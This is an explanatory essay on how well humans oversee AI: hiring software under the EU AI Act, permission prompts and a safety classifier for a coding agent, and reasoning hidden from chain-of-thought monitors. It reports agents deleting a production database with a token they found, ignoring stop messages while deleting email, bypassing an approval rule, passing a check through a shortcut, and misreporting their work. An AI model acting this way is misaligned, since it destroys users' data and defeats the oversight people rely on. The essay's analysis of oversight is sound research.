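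She could oversee the software better if, before seeing any scores, she read a random sample of the applications, including some from the bottom of the ranking, and decided which applicants deserved an interview. She would then compare her choices with the software's and look into the disagreements. The company would give her time for this and let her reopen the whole list or stop using the tool if she found a pattern of bad rejections.

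She would still miss some flaws. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) reports that large language models prefer CVs they wrote themselves to those written by people, even when the quality is the same. In simulations of hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who wrote their CVs with the same model that evaluated them were 23 to 60 percent more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own.

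If ten of 100 applicants who wrote their own CVs reached the shortlist, about 12 to 16 of 100 equally good applicants who used the model would reach it. A recruiter who read the shortlist would find only competent candidates and have no reason to object. To discover the flaw, someone would have to give the software many pairs of CVs, each pair describing the same career, with one version written by a person and the other by the model. The company could have a tester do this before the recruiter used the tool.

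### Four conditions for an effective overseer

The example shows why a list of controls is not enough. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) defines effective oversight by its ability to reduce risk and proposes four conditions that the overseer must meet.

| Condition | What it means for the recruiter | Closest requirement in the law |
|---|---|---|
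| Causal power | Her decisions change who gets an interview | Overseers can override outputs and stop the system, and have the authority to do so |
| Epistemic access | She knows enough about the applicants and the software's weaknesses to see when to step in | Overseers can understand the system's limits and interpret its output, and have competence and training |
| Self-control | She can stay attentive and carry out what she decides | Overseers can choose not to use an output and remain aware of automation bias |
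| Fitting intentions | She wants to prevent unfair rejections | Little direct equivalent |

A button gives the overseer causal power only if it works and her colleagues act on the result. Sterz and colleagues call a control that makes no real difference a "pseudo-option". Epistemic access requires the overseer to know that a risk exists and which action would reduce it, though her knowledge need not be perfect. Self-control can fail because the overseer is exhausted, or because the job is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders.

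They also require the first three conditions for moral responsibility, following the theory by Fischer and Ravizza that appears in the debate over weapons. Fitting intentions are an extra requirement, because a person can be responsible for an outcome without caring about preventing harm. For example, a racist who oversees university admissions could use the override button to lower the rankings of applicants of colour.

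Less extreme conflicts are probably more common. The recruiter may have to prevent unfairness and also invite only the candidates who look strongest. If the software undervalues some group, she can't do both, because correcting the error means inviting people who look weaker on the screen. The law's heavy penalties give companies a reason to comply, but they don't resolve the recruiter's conflict.

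The list in Article 14 includes understanding the system's output but does not mention its input. Article 26 requires deployers to ensure that input data they control is relevant and sufficiently representative, but it does not require the overseer to understand it. A recruiter may understand how the software calculated a score without knowing that it misread a foreign qualification. Sterz and colleagues argue that their conditions would help courts and standards bodies notice such gaps. Their conditions are also vague about how much power or knowledge is enough, which the researchers defend by arguing that different jobs require different amounts.

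*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) builds on the four conditions with ideas from research on what makes work motivating. It suggests that a satisfying job could encourage fitting intentions, but grants that designers may be unable to stop an overseer with bad ones.

### Evidence that overseers miss errors

The most influential criticism of such laws is *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021). Green collected 41 policy documents, 23 of them proposed or passed laws, and compared what they expected of people with research on how people use algorithms. Some policies restricted only decisions made "solely" by computer, so an agency could avoid the restriction by having someone approve every output. Others required human discretion or "meaningful" oversight. Like Article 14, the strictest policies required overseers to be able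 to override the algorithm, understand it and avoid relying on it too much.

Green found that people who can override an algorithm often do so in the wrong cases. In several parts of the United States, judges frequently detained defendants whom a risk-assessment tool had recommended for release. They also often made harsher decisions about Black defendants than about white defendants with the same score. Explanations did not reliably help, and some made people trust incorrect recommendations more. Automation bias persisted even after training and explicit instructions to check the system.

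Police using live facial recognition in London made the opposite mistake of trusting the system too much. They judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were. This raises doubts about the Act's exception to the two-person check, which may exempt police, among others.

Green's second objection is that oversight makes a bad system seem acceptable. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score that changes no sentences is useless, and that if it does change them, its errors are still a concern despite the judge's discretion.

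Green also cites contrary evidence from a study of a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff were able to override many of the algorithm's errors. The review predates the Act's final text, so it cannot show how overseers with the training and authority that Article 26 requires would perform.

### An experiment with recruiters and bankers

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, tested human oversight with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). Each looked at 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to.

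The applicants were real people from an earlier stage, in which 528 members of the public spent five minutes adding up numbers and decided how much of a loan to pay back. The researchers used the results to train two kinds of AI. A "generic" version used gender and nationality, and favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. A "fair" version used neither. About a third of the professionals received advice from the generic AI, a third from the fair AI, and a third from neither.

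Participants who received advice saw how much each characteristic contributed to an applicant's grade. The researchers also warned users of the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Those users therefore had much of what Article 14 requires, including an explanation, a warning about the system's limitations and complete freedom to disregard it.

Professionals followed the discriminatory AI as much as others followed the fair one. Without AI, the professionals tended to favour women and Germans. The fair AI removed the bias against men but did not reduce the nationality bias. With the generic AI, the professionals were biased against women instead of men, and they discriminated against Italians.

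Yet even when the AI graded one applicant two points higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the problem as algorithm aversion, an unwillingness to take an algorithm's advice, rather than automation bias. Even a weak influence can change many decisions. A warning about automation bias would also not stop people from letting their own prejudices override a fair recommendation.

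The experiment has an important limitation as a test of the law. The professionals earned more if the applicant they chose did more sums or repaid more money, and nobody had given them the job of preventing discrimination. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, they had power and information but no particular reason to have fitting intentions. The same may be true in real workplaces. In follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 participants, people put their company's interests before their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

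*Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), from the research service's EU Policy Lab, therefore recommends moving from relying on individuals to an integrated system. This system would include clear rules for overriding the AI, continuous monitoring of outcomes, and data that show decision-makers their own possible biases.

### An experiment in which oversight helped

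A newer study of recruiters is more encouraging. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) compared the gender fairness of the AI's recommendations alone, recruiters' selections from those recommendations, and recruiters' own manual searches. On a scale where higher scores are fairer, the AI alone scored at most 0.699, recruiters selecting from its recommendations scored 0.791, and recruiters searching without AI scored 0.813.

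The recruiters closed about four-fifths of the gap between the AI's best score and that of an unaided search. They did best when they searched manually after reviewing the AI's recommendations, perhaps because seeing a lopsided list prompted them to look for the people it had left out.

This contradicts the strongest version of Green's argument, that people cannot reliably correct an algorithm, though for only one kind of error. It does not show that the recruiters found better candidates. It also suggests that oversight is more likely to work when people are fairer than the AI to begin with and can choose options it did not recommend, as was true of these recruiters. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment had biases of their own and could choose only between the two people they were shown.

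Green wants institutions to settle such questions before they use an algorithm. A government agency would have to justify the tool in writing, with evidence that its staff can oversee it and that it improves their decisions. The public would have to review and approve the justification before the agency could use the tool. The company with 300 applicants could run a smaller test, in which recruiters review rankings with known errors. If the recruiters missed most of the errors, the company would have to change the tool, change the recruiters' job, or stop using the tool.

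### Accountability and the right to object

Human oversight has purposes besides catching errors. *Better together*, a defence of oversight under the AI Act, connects it to a broad idea of fairness that includes accountability and empathy as well as correcting bias. On this view, a rejected job applicant should be able to find out who made the decision, ask that person for reasons, and get a hearing from someone who can understand their circumstances. A recruiter could provide this even if she were no better than the software at choosing candidates.

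The experiments on hiring decisions do not test this, so they cannot refute it. But accountability depends on some of the same conditions as catching errors. Green argues that oversight rules shift blame from the officials who chose an algorithm to front-line staff with little control over it, much as Elish described in her work on moral crumple zones. If the recruiter never saw the 280 applications the software put aside, she can only repeat the score it gave when asked to explain why it rejected one of them.

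*Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment on a drone crash in which participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable about the situation and less causally connected to the crash than those who had one. These feelings do not determine who is responsible, but a company that wants its overseers to take responsibility has a reason to give them real choices.

The right to object raises a separate problem, because the recruiter works for the company that rejected the applicant. Zhu and Cai argue that people affected by an AI system need their own channels for notice, challenge and remedy. Article 26 gives applicants notice that the company uses AI. Article 86 adds a right to an explanation of the AI's role in some decisions, but not a right to appeal them.

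Green is also sceptical of appeals, since they come after the harm, can be slow, and help only people who know how to use them. But the experiments are less relevant to appeals than to routine review, because their participants saw the same information as the AI. An applicant who appeals can supply something new, such as proof that the software misread a foreign degree, and a reviewer can correct that mistake without being better than the software at ranking 300 people.

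## Claude Code: approving and interrupting a coding agent

Like the recruiter, programmers who work with an AI agent must decide whether to accept what a computer proposes, and they can face that choice hundreds of times a day. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, edits files and runs commands on the programmer's computer. Until August 2026, it asked for permission by default before doing either. Anthropic then began to hand most of these decisions to an automated check, after a test in which people approved about six in seven dangerous commands.

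The company argues that people can supervise an agent well by stepping in when it matters, without approving every step. This requires people to notice when to step in and the agent to stop when told. In two incidents in the first half of 2026, people could not stop an agent in time.

### What a permission prompt asks

A permission prompt shows one action and waits for the user to approve or refuse it. The user can also choose "don't ask again" or write a rule that allows a whole type of command in advance.

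A reviewer needs some knowledge to judge even a short command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case in which a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (branches are parallel versions of a project's code). The agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete those that matched a pattern. The user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. A reviewer would have to notice that the command applied to the server and remember exactly what the user had asked for to catch this at an approval prompt.

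Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it starts work. In this case, the plan might have read "delete every branch on the server that nobody has changed since March", and the misunderstanding would have been obvious before the agent ran anything. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users reject 39 percent of plans but only 3 percent of permission prompts. This gap suggests that people read plans before they answer. It does not prove that they spot more danger in plans, because most commands are harmless and someone may reject a plan only because they would prefer a different design.

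Approving a plan does not settle what the agent does next. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that experienced developers tend to treat the plan as a "faithful proxy" for the agent's later actions. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to find 6,623 complaints about agents' conduct in posts from eight Reddit communities. In 11.5 percent of the complaints, the agent had departed from an agreed plan or from the course the user expected. Reviewing a plan is a good way to catch a misunderstood request, but the agent can still issue a bad command halfway through the work.

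Many users have stopped checking commands. Anthropic calls this approval fatigue, meaning that people no longer pay close attention to what they approve. By June 2026, almost half of command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule to allow some commands without a prompt, often one broad enough to allow nearly anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. Any replacement for the prompts therefore has to be compared with what users actually do, which is often to click "approve" without checking or to bypass the prompts.

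### The test with planted commands

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked in an environment built for the study rather than on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so the displayed command never ran.

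The testers refused the command 143 times (13.6 percent). The automated check, a classifier that sorts actions into safe and risky, blocked 937 of the same commands (89 percent). Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and that testers refused six that the classifier allowed. The remaining numbers in this table were calculated by subtraction.

| | Person refused | Person approved | Total |
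|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The second row covers the 116 commands that got past the classifier. The testers caught six of them, about 5 percent, well below their overall rate, so they would have added little as a backup. The commands the classifier missed were apparently hard for people too. Two successive checks are much less useful when they tend to miss the same things, as the Patriot crews found.

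People also became worse at catching dangerous commands during a session. They stopped about 17 percent of them early on and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This is good evidence of fatigue, but fatigue cannot be the main reason for the misses, because even at the start people let through about five out of six dangerous commands.

The testers had little reason to look hard, because they could not damage anything they cared about and nobody had told them to watch for danger. Developers protecting their own company's database might do better. They might also do worse, because the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful, and a developer who has used an agent for months has clicked through far more than 50 prompts. The 13.6 percent is best read as the rate for people who are trying to get a coding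 job done and treat the prompts as an interruption.

Anthropic does not report how often the testers refused harmless commands. This rate matters because a reviewer who refused every command would score 100 percent but be useless. The classifier's rate is available from an earlier evaluation, in which it blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 real actions from Anthropic employees' sessions.

### Two dangerous commands in one session

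Suppose a session contains two dangerous commands, and a reviewer has a 13.6 percent chance of stopping each one, independently of the other. The reviewer would stop both in about 1.8 percent of sessions (0.136 × 0.136), or one in 54, and miss both in about 75 percent (0.864 × 0.864). If both commands came late in a long session, when the detection rate is 5 percent, the reviewer would stop both in only one session in 400. The classifier, with a detection rate of 89 percent, would stop both in 79 percent of sessions and let at least one through in the other 21 percent.

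The 1.8 percent chance of stopping both commands assumes that catching one is independent of catching the other, which is doubtful. Perhaps a few reviewers read every prompt and the rest read none. If 13.6 percent of people caught everything and the others caught nothing, the chance of stopping both would be 13.6 percent. Each tester met only one planted command, so the test could not measure how consistent individual reviewers are. A company could measure this by planting several commands in the same session. If some reviewers are consistently careful, it would make sense to give them the riskiest work.

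### How the classifier decides

On 14 August 2026, the new arrangement, which Anthropic calls auto mode, became the default for new sessions on individual and team plans. The agent can read files and edit the project without a check, because the user can review and reverse those edits. Most other actions, such as running shell commands or fetching web pages, go to the classifier. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot influence its decision.

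The classifier is weakest at determining whether the user has consented to an action. Anthropic's earlier evaluation used 52 real cases in which the agent had tried to do more than the user wanted, and the classifier missed 17 percent of them. In most of the misses that the company examined, the classifier had detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. A user who asks an agent to "clean up" a set of proposed changes has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history, and would recognise this at once if they were reading along.

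Anthropic calls auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully, and it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The test therefore supports replacing reviewers who are not really reviewing, but not the broader claim that software reviews commands better than people.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user about each action. The crew of Flight 447 had trouble with this kind of handover. The prompts return just when the agent has repeatedly tried something that looks dangerous, and the user may not have looked at the work for an hour.

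Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 percent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. This is consistent with the test result but is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and the two groups may have been doing different work, and because a model graded the harm.

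Anthropic has a commercial interest in fewer approval prompts. It reports that business customers who adopted auto mode complete about 25 percent more pull requests (batches of code changes submitted for review). It also promotes auto mode as a way to leave its newest models running for hours, and in its article it compares Claude Code favourably with Codex, OpenAI's rival agent. This doesn't make the counts wrong, but Anthropic chose to compare the classifier with hired testers in a practice environment. A trial with developers who had been warned about planted commands in their own projects would show how much better people can do when they have a reason to look.

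### More automatic approval and more interruptions

Users had been moving away from step-by-step approval before the default changed. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in roughly 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 percent.

The same experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with about 5 percent for new users. A turn began when the agent started working and ended when it finished, asked a question or was stopped by the user.

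Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users check each action beforehand and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The reasons for interrupting partly support this interpretation. In 32 percent of a large sample of interruptions, the user was correcting the agent or supplying technical information it lacked, which is hard to do without following the work.

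Users also interrupted the agent for reasons that have less to do with oversight. In 17 percent of the sample the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in another 14 percent the user had got enough help or wanted to do the next step personally. A user who returns from a break, finds the agent stuck and stops it adds to the interruption rate without having supervised the work. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the product's default settings pushed beginners towards approving each action.

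The Decoder, a technology news site, summed up the finding by saying that experienced users "don't intervene much more often" than beginners. Experienced users interrupt about 9 turns in 100, about four more than beginners do. The other 91 run without interruption, and the data cannot show whether anyone was watching.

The number of interruptions is a poor measure of supervision, because a rise among customers and a fall among employees can both be read as good signs. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. A more useful measure would be the share of an agent's harmful actions that people stop before they take effect. The August test measured this for prompts, but nobody has published a similar figure for people who watch and interrupt.

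For now, the safest reading is that experienced users supervise differently, and probably check individual actions less closely. This may be sensible for code, which people can test and compare before releasing it, but it is riskier for work where checking the result takes as much expertise as producing it.

The agent can also hand control back. On complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. Responding to such a pause is far easier than taking over a moving car, because the agent waits while the person thinks. But the pause depends on the agent recognising that it is unsure.

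Anthropic concludes that regulators should ask whether people can monitor the agent and intervene, rather than require them to approve every action. Two failures from 2026 show how much people need in order to monitor and intervene.

### Nine seconds

In April 2026 PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental businesses, lost its production database, which its customers relied on. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports founder Jeremy Crane's account that Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the database with a single request to the company's cloud provider, Railway. The request also wiped the backups that Railway kept with the database, and the outage lasted 30 hours.

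The agent was doing routine work on a test version of the system when it ran into mismatched login credentials. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, using an access token it had found. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, add that the company had obtained this token for managing web domains, and that nothing showed it could also delete live data. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database in 9 seconds"* reports that the data was eventually recovered, and warns that some of the details come from the chatbot's own explanation.

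Most drivers in experiments needed less than nine seconds to take the wheel, but they had an alarm and knew what to do. The deletion was a single request, so it may have been too late to stop it once the agent had sent it. Better attention would hardly have helped, but a token that could only manage domains would have prevented the loss, and so would a rule at Railway that delayed large deletions by a day. If backups had been stored somewhere else, the deletion would have been only a nuisance.

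### A stop command that did not work

Summer Yue is the director of safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, so few people are better prepared to supervise an agent. In February 2026 she gave OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, access to her email. Gizmodo reports that it ran on a Mac Mini, a small desktop computer, and that she had told it to "confirm before acting". The agent started deleting her messages without asking.

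Yue sent several messages telling the agent to stop, but it carried on. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she wrote. She ran to the computer and ended all the agent's processes there, as a screenshot in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* shows. By then, according to Wang and colleagues, the agent had permanently deleted more than 200 emails.

Her messages and her final action worked differently. A "stop" message is more text for the model to consider, and the agent may not get to it until it has finished a step, or may give it too little weight. Ending the process shuts down the program regardless of what the model would have done next. Wang and colleagues make the same point about limits set in advance. An instruction such as "confirm before acting" is a request that other requests can outweigh, and it cannot block any action.

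| What a stop command needs | PocketOS | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| A channel that reaches the running program | Nobody had a chance to use one | Messages from the phone failed, but ending the processes worked |
| Time to notice and act | About nine seconds | Enough to watch the deletions and run to the computer |
| Actions that someone can undo | The backups disappeared with the database, and recovery came later | More than 200 emails were gone for good |

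If actions are easy to undo, a slow or faulty stop does much less harm. Suppose an agent deletes three emails a second and its owner needs a minute to notice, try her phone and reach the computer. She loses 180 emails. If the agent could only move emails to a bin that empties after 30 days, she could restore them all. The mail service would have to enforce this limit, since an agent with permission to empty the bin could still delete the emails permanently.

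Wang and colleagues collected 695 publicly reported failures involving AI agents and the people who use or encounter them. In 60 cases, people could see the failure but had no real chance to stop it, and in 54 of those the agent was working largely on its own. In another 42, someone tried and failed to stop the agent or hand the matter to a person. The counts cover only failures that reached the news, so they don't measure how common each failure is. The researchers conclude that most products offer little between letting an agent run and switching it off.

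### Asking less often, at the right moments

One response is to ask people for approval less often but require more thought each time. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) propose adding "cognitive friction" selectively. Routine, low-risk work would run without interruption. When the stakes or the uncertainty rose, the system would ask more of the person, such as a written justification, and it would always ask before an irreversible action. They warn that if the system asks too often, people will approve out of habit.

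In its February study, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 percent of agents' actions through its public programming interface were irreversible. An agent that asked for approval only before irreversible actions would raise eight questions per 1,000 actions, few enough for a person to read.

But something has to pick out the right eight. At PocketOS, nobody had realised that the token could delete live data. Yue had asked for this kind of confirmation and did not get it. In December 2025 an Amazon coding agent called Kiro inherited an engineer's access rights, which let it bypass a rule that two people must approve changes to live systems, and a cloud service in mainland China went down for about 13 hours. A confirmation step is much more dependable if the cloud provider or mail service enforces it and treats the agent as a separate user with fewer rights than its owner.

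Mitchell and colleagues also want friction at strategic points, but they think there is a more basic problem than the number of prompts. In their view, "oversight degrades the overseer", much as Bainbridge argued about plant operators. They want developers to build interfaces that help users regain their understanding of what the agent is doing. They want employers to rotate the people who supervise agents, train them to recognise their own fatigue and give them ways to keep up their skills. They also warn of a feedback loop, in which developers train future models on the approvals of people who were not paying attention.

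Much of Tomašev and colleagues' evidence that oversight erodes skill comes from other kinds of automation or from people using chatbots. Nobody has yet followed a group of programmers for years to see whether supervising agents makes them worse reviewers. It is still reasonable to expect this, and Tomašev and colleagues suggest that systems might sometimes give people tasks an AI could have done, to keep them in practice.

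### A fly that stood in for the group

Selective friction also depends on the system being able to tell when something is doubtful. Fieldwork by Passi and Singh suggests that it may often be unable to. For *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, they followed scientists in a computational biology laboratory who were testing how well Claude Code and other agents do ordinary laboratory tasks. Passi also worked on the paper by Mitchell and colleagues, so the two sources are not independent, but the fieldwork adds new cases.

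In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The laboratory's method is to calculate an average for each fly and then average across the group. The agent instead used one fly's data for all of them. By luck, that fly moved at nearly the same speeds as the group, so the numbers fell within the allowed range and the agent passed. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong". The scientists found the shortcut only when they reviewed the agent's steps.

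A system that asks for help when it is uncertain would probably not have asked here, because nothing had failed and the answer looked fine. Asking before irreversible actions would not have helped either, since the scientists could redo anything the analysis changed. The driverless cars that entered a closed freeway had the same weakness.

An even smaller error in the laboratory came from how programming languages number items. Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame. The program still runs, and the graph looks plausible.

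Reading everything the agent did is rarely practical. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to answer one question about the birthplaces of American presidents. The messages totalled 7,230 words and would take about half an hour to read. The lead researcher in the laboratory relied instead on a few well-chosen checks. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so he plotted the positions of two leg tips and checked whether the lines rose and fell in turn. If they did not, the agent was analysing the wrong thing. The plot took seconds to read, though it could look right even when the labels were one frame off.

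Someone who knew how flies walk came up with that check, and the designers of a general-purpose agent could not have built it in. Passi and Singh argue that a pause button doesn't help people who cannot tell what the agent has done or when to press it. They want builders to show the cues that matter for each kind of work, and employers to give reviewers the time and authority to act on them.

Giving the agent more detailed instructions at the start also has drawbacks. The scientists argued over how much of the method to put in the prompt. The agent filled gaps in a short prompt with its own assumptions and did slightly worse. But a long prompt required the scientists to spell out so much that they did part of the work themselves, and in one small experiment it also cost more to run.

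### Serious failures that are hard to notice

The study by Mittal and colleagues suggests that the fly case may be typical in that more serious failures tend to be harder to notice. They sorted the Reddit complaints into 23 types of failure and showed descriptions of the types to 73 experienced users of AI agents. The users generally expected the types they judged more serious to be harder to notice (the correlation between seriousness and expected ease of noticing was −0.61, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relation). They rated an agent bypassing a security control to get on with its task as the most serious type.

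These are ratings of short scenarios, and only 14 to 17 people judged each type. People who had experienced a failure rated it as less serious and easier to notice than those who had only imagined it, so part of the pattern may be fear of the unfamiliar. Neither the complaints nor the memories include failures that nobody noticed.

The complaints also bear on how often an agent should ask. Users complained 276 times about agents that took a consequential step without asking, and 81 times about agents that asked needlessly. In the survey, they rated needless questions among the least serious failures. But needless questions wear reviewers down until they stop reading, so these questions may be helping serious failures get through.

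Mittal and colleagues recommend letting users preview a whole task in a trial run and grouping the agent's actions by goal while it works. When the agent finishes, they recommend showing users evidence such as screenshots or a short replay instead of relying on the agent's own report. The agent had misreported what it did in about a tenth of the complaints.

Programmers already have a tool of this kind in the "diff", a list of every line that changed. One participant no longer trusted the agent's summary and had learned to read the diff before accepting any work. A diff shows the changes even if the agent is dishonest or unaware that something is wrong. If the agent in the laboratory had been editing a shared program, the diff would have included the line that picked out a single fly, but only a reader who knew the laboratory's method would have recognized the mistake.

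## GPT-6 Astra: intervening in reasoning that people can only partly read

A diff shows what a coding agent changed but not why. Developers who want the reasons can look at the chain of thought, the text a reasoning model writes for itself while working on a problem. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which tends to write less of this text than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and can solve much harder problems without writing any.

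Two days before the release, a news report claimed that Astra does part of its thinking in a loop that produces no text. This alarmed safety researchers, because reading the chain of thought is one of the few ways to find out what a model is about to do. OpenAI's chief scientist replied that the reporting was confused and that the company had worked to preserve its ability to monitor the chain of thought.

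### Why a model writes notes to itself

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To choose the next token, it passes a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, through a stack of layers that each change the numbers. The top layer produces a token, which the model adds to the text before starting again at the bottom layer. An ordinary model uses the same number of layers for every token, however hard the question is.

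Some problems take more steps than one pass through a model's layers allows. Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, gives the example of finding two numbers that add up to 10 and multiply to 21. The model tries 5 and 5, gets a product of 25, and then tries 3 and 7. Once the model has written down the failed attempt, it can read that text and continue from there, much as a person does long multiplication on paper.

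The model also carries some information forward without writing it down. When it processes a new token, each layer can use what lower layers computed for earlier tokens, but this information only moves from lower layers to higher ones. In an ordinary model, only the written token goes from the top layer back to the bottom, so a long line of reasoning has to pass through the text at some point.

Companies adopted chain-of-thought reasoning because it made models more capable, but it also helped people oversee them. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), researchers from several rival companies, universities and institutes described this benefit as a fragile opportunity for safety. Monitorability is how well an observer can detect what a model is doing from its chain of thought, its actions or both. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*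 reports that reading the reasoning can be far more effective than watching actions and outputs alone.

The observer is usually another AI model, because agents write far more than people could read. Since its first reasoning model, OpenAI has hidden most of this text from most users and offered summaries instead. When the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Astra on long simulated cybersecurity tasks, up to 80 percent of the summaries were missing.

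### Recurrent depth

In a design called recurrent depth, or a looped transformer, the hidden state goes through some of the layers several times before the model writes the next token. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese*, a blog post about Astra, uses a model with four layers as an example. The hidden state goes through layer 1, then through layers 2 and 3 three times, and finally through layer 4. The model stores only four layers, but its effective depth is the number of layers the hidden state passes through:

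1 + (2 × 3) + 1 = 8

The same sum works for real models. Raschka describes three whose designs are public.

| Model | Layers outside the loop | Layers in the loop | Passes | Effective depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanbeige4.2-3B | 0 | 22 | 2 | 44 |
| Ouro-Thinking 2.6B | 0 | 48 | 4 | 192 |
| A research model from 2025, set to 8 passes | 4 | 4 | 8 | 36 |
| The same research model, set to 64 passes | 4 | 4 | 64 | 260 |

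Looping mainly saves memory, because the model reuses the same stored layers. It doesn't save much computation, since running 22 layers twice takes about as much work as running 44 layers once. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model*, mentions studies in which looped models matched ordinary ones with 50 to 90 percent less computing power. Raschka describes a September 2026 comparison in which computation per token and total size were roughly equal, and the estimated saving in training was much smaller, about 7 to 18 percent.

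Repeating a layer is also less useful than adding a new one, because it gives the model no extra room to store knowledge. In one set of experiments, repeating layers improved performance on multi-step maths problems but barely changed how much the model could memorise.

A looped model can still write a chain of thought. The loop ends each time the model produces a token, so looping changes how much work the model can do between tokens.

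An older experiment went further and replaced some of the written reasoning. In 2024, Hao and colleagues at Meta built Coconut ("chain of continuous thought"), which feeds the hidden state from a model's last layer back in as the next input, where a word would normally go. With GPT-2, a small model, this raised the score on a set of logic puzzles from 77.5 percent with written reasoning to 97 percent, but lowered the score on school maths problems from about 43 percent to 34.

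With Coconut, a model can reason for as many steps as the designer allows without producing any words. Some researchers call such unwritten reasoning "neuralese". Recurrent depth is a milder change because the computation still passes through a written token after a limited number of layers.

### How much fits in a token

Designers are tempted to have models reason in hidden states instead of words because a hidden state can hold much more information. If a model chooses from 200,000 tokens, each token conveys at most log₂ 200,000, or about 17.6 bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. If the hidden state is a list of 4,096 numbers stored in 16 bits each, it can hold up to 65,536 bits, about 3,700 times as much.

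This is an upper limit, and a model uses far less, because many of the numbers rise and fall together and small changes to them usually don't affect the result. A photograph of a shopping list may similarly take up several megabytes, although the list contains only a dozen words. A token also usually conveys less than its limit, because readers can often guess the next word. The ratio therefore shows that a short description in words cannot capture everything a hidden state could contain, but it doesn't measure how much reasoning a model hides.

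### The dispute in September 2026

On 1 September the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in Astra, citing an anonymous source with knowledge of the model's development. As Hashim (2026) recounts in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt responded that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines.

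Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of the company's current models, including Astra, "is within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023. He did not confirm or deny that Astra uses a loop. OpenAI has not published how many layers GPT-4 has. Astral Codex Ten guesses 120 for the sake of argument. Astra's effective depth would then be at most 240.

On this view, looping a model's layers is no worse than adding more layers, which companies had done for years without complaint. Suppose working out a harmful plan takes 1,000 layers of processing in a row. A model with 100 layers would need ten passes and would write a token on each one. A model with 200 layers would need five passes, so an observer would have fewer tokens to read. A model that looped its 100 layers ten times could do all the work before writing anything.

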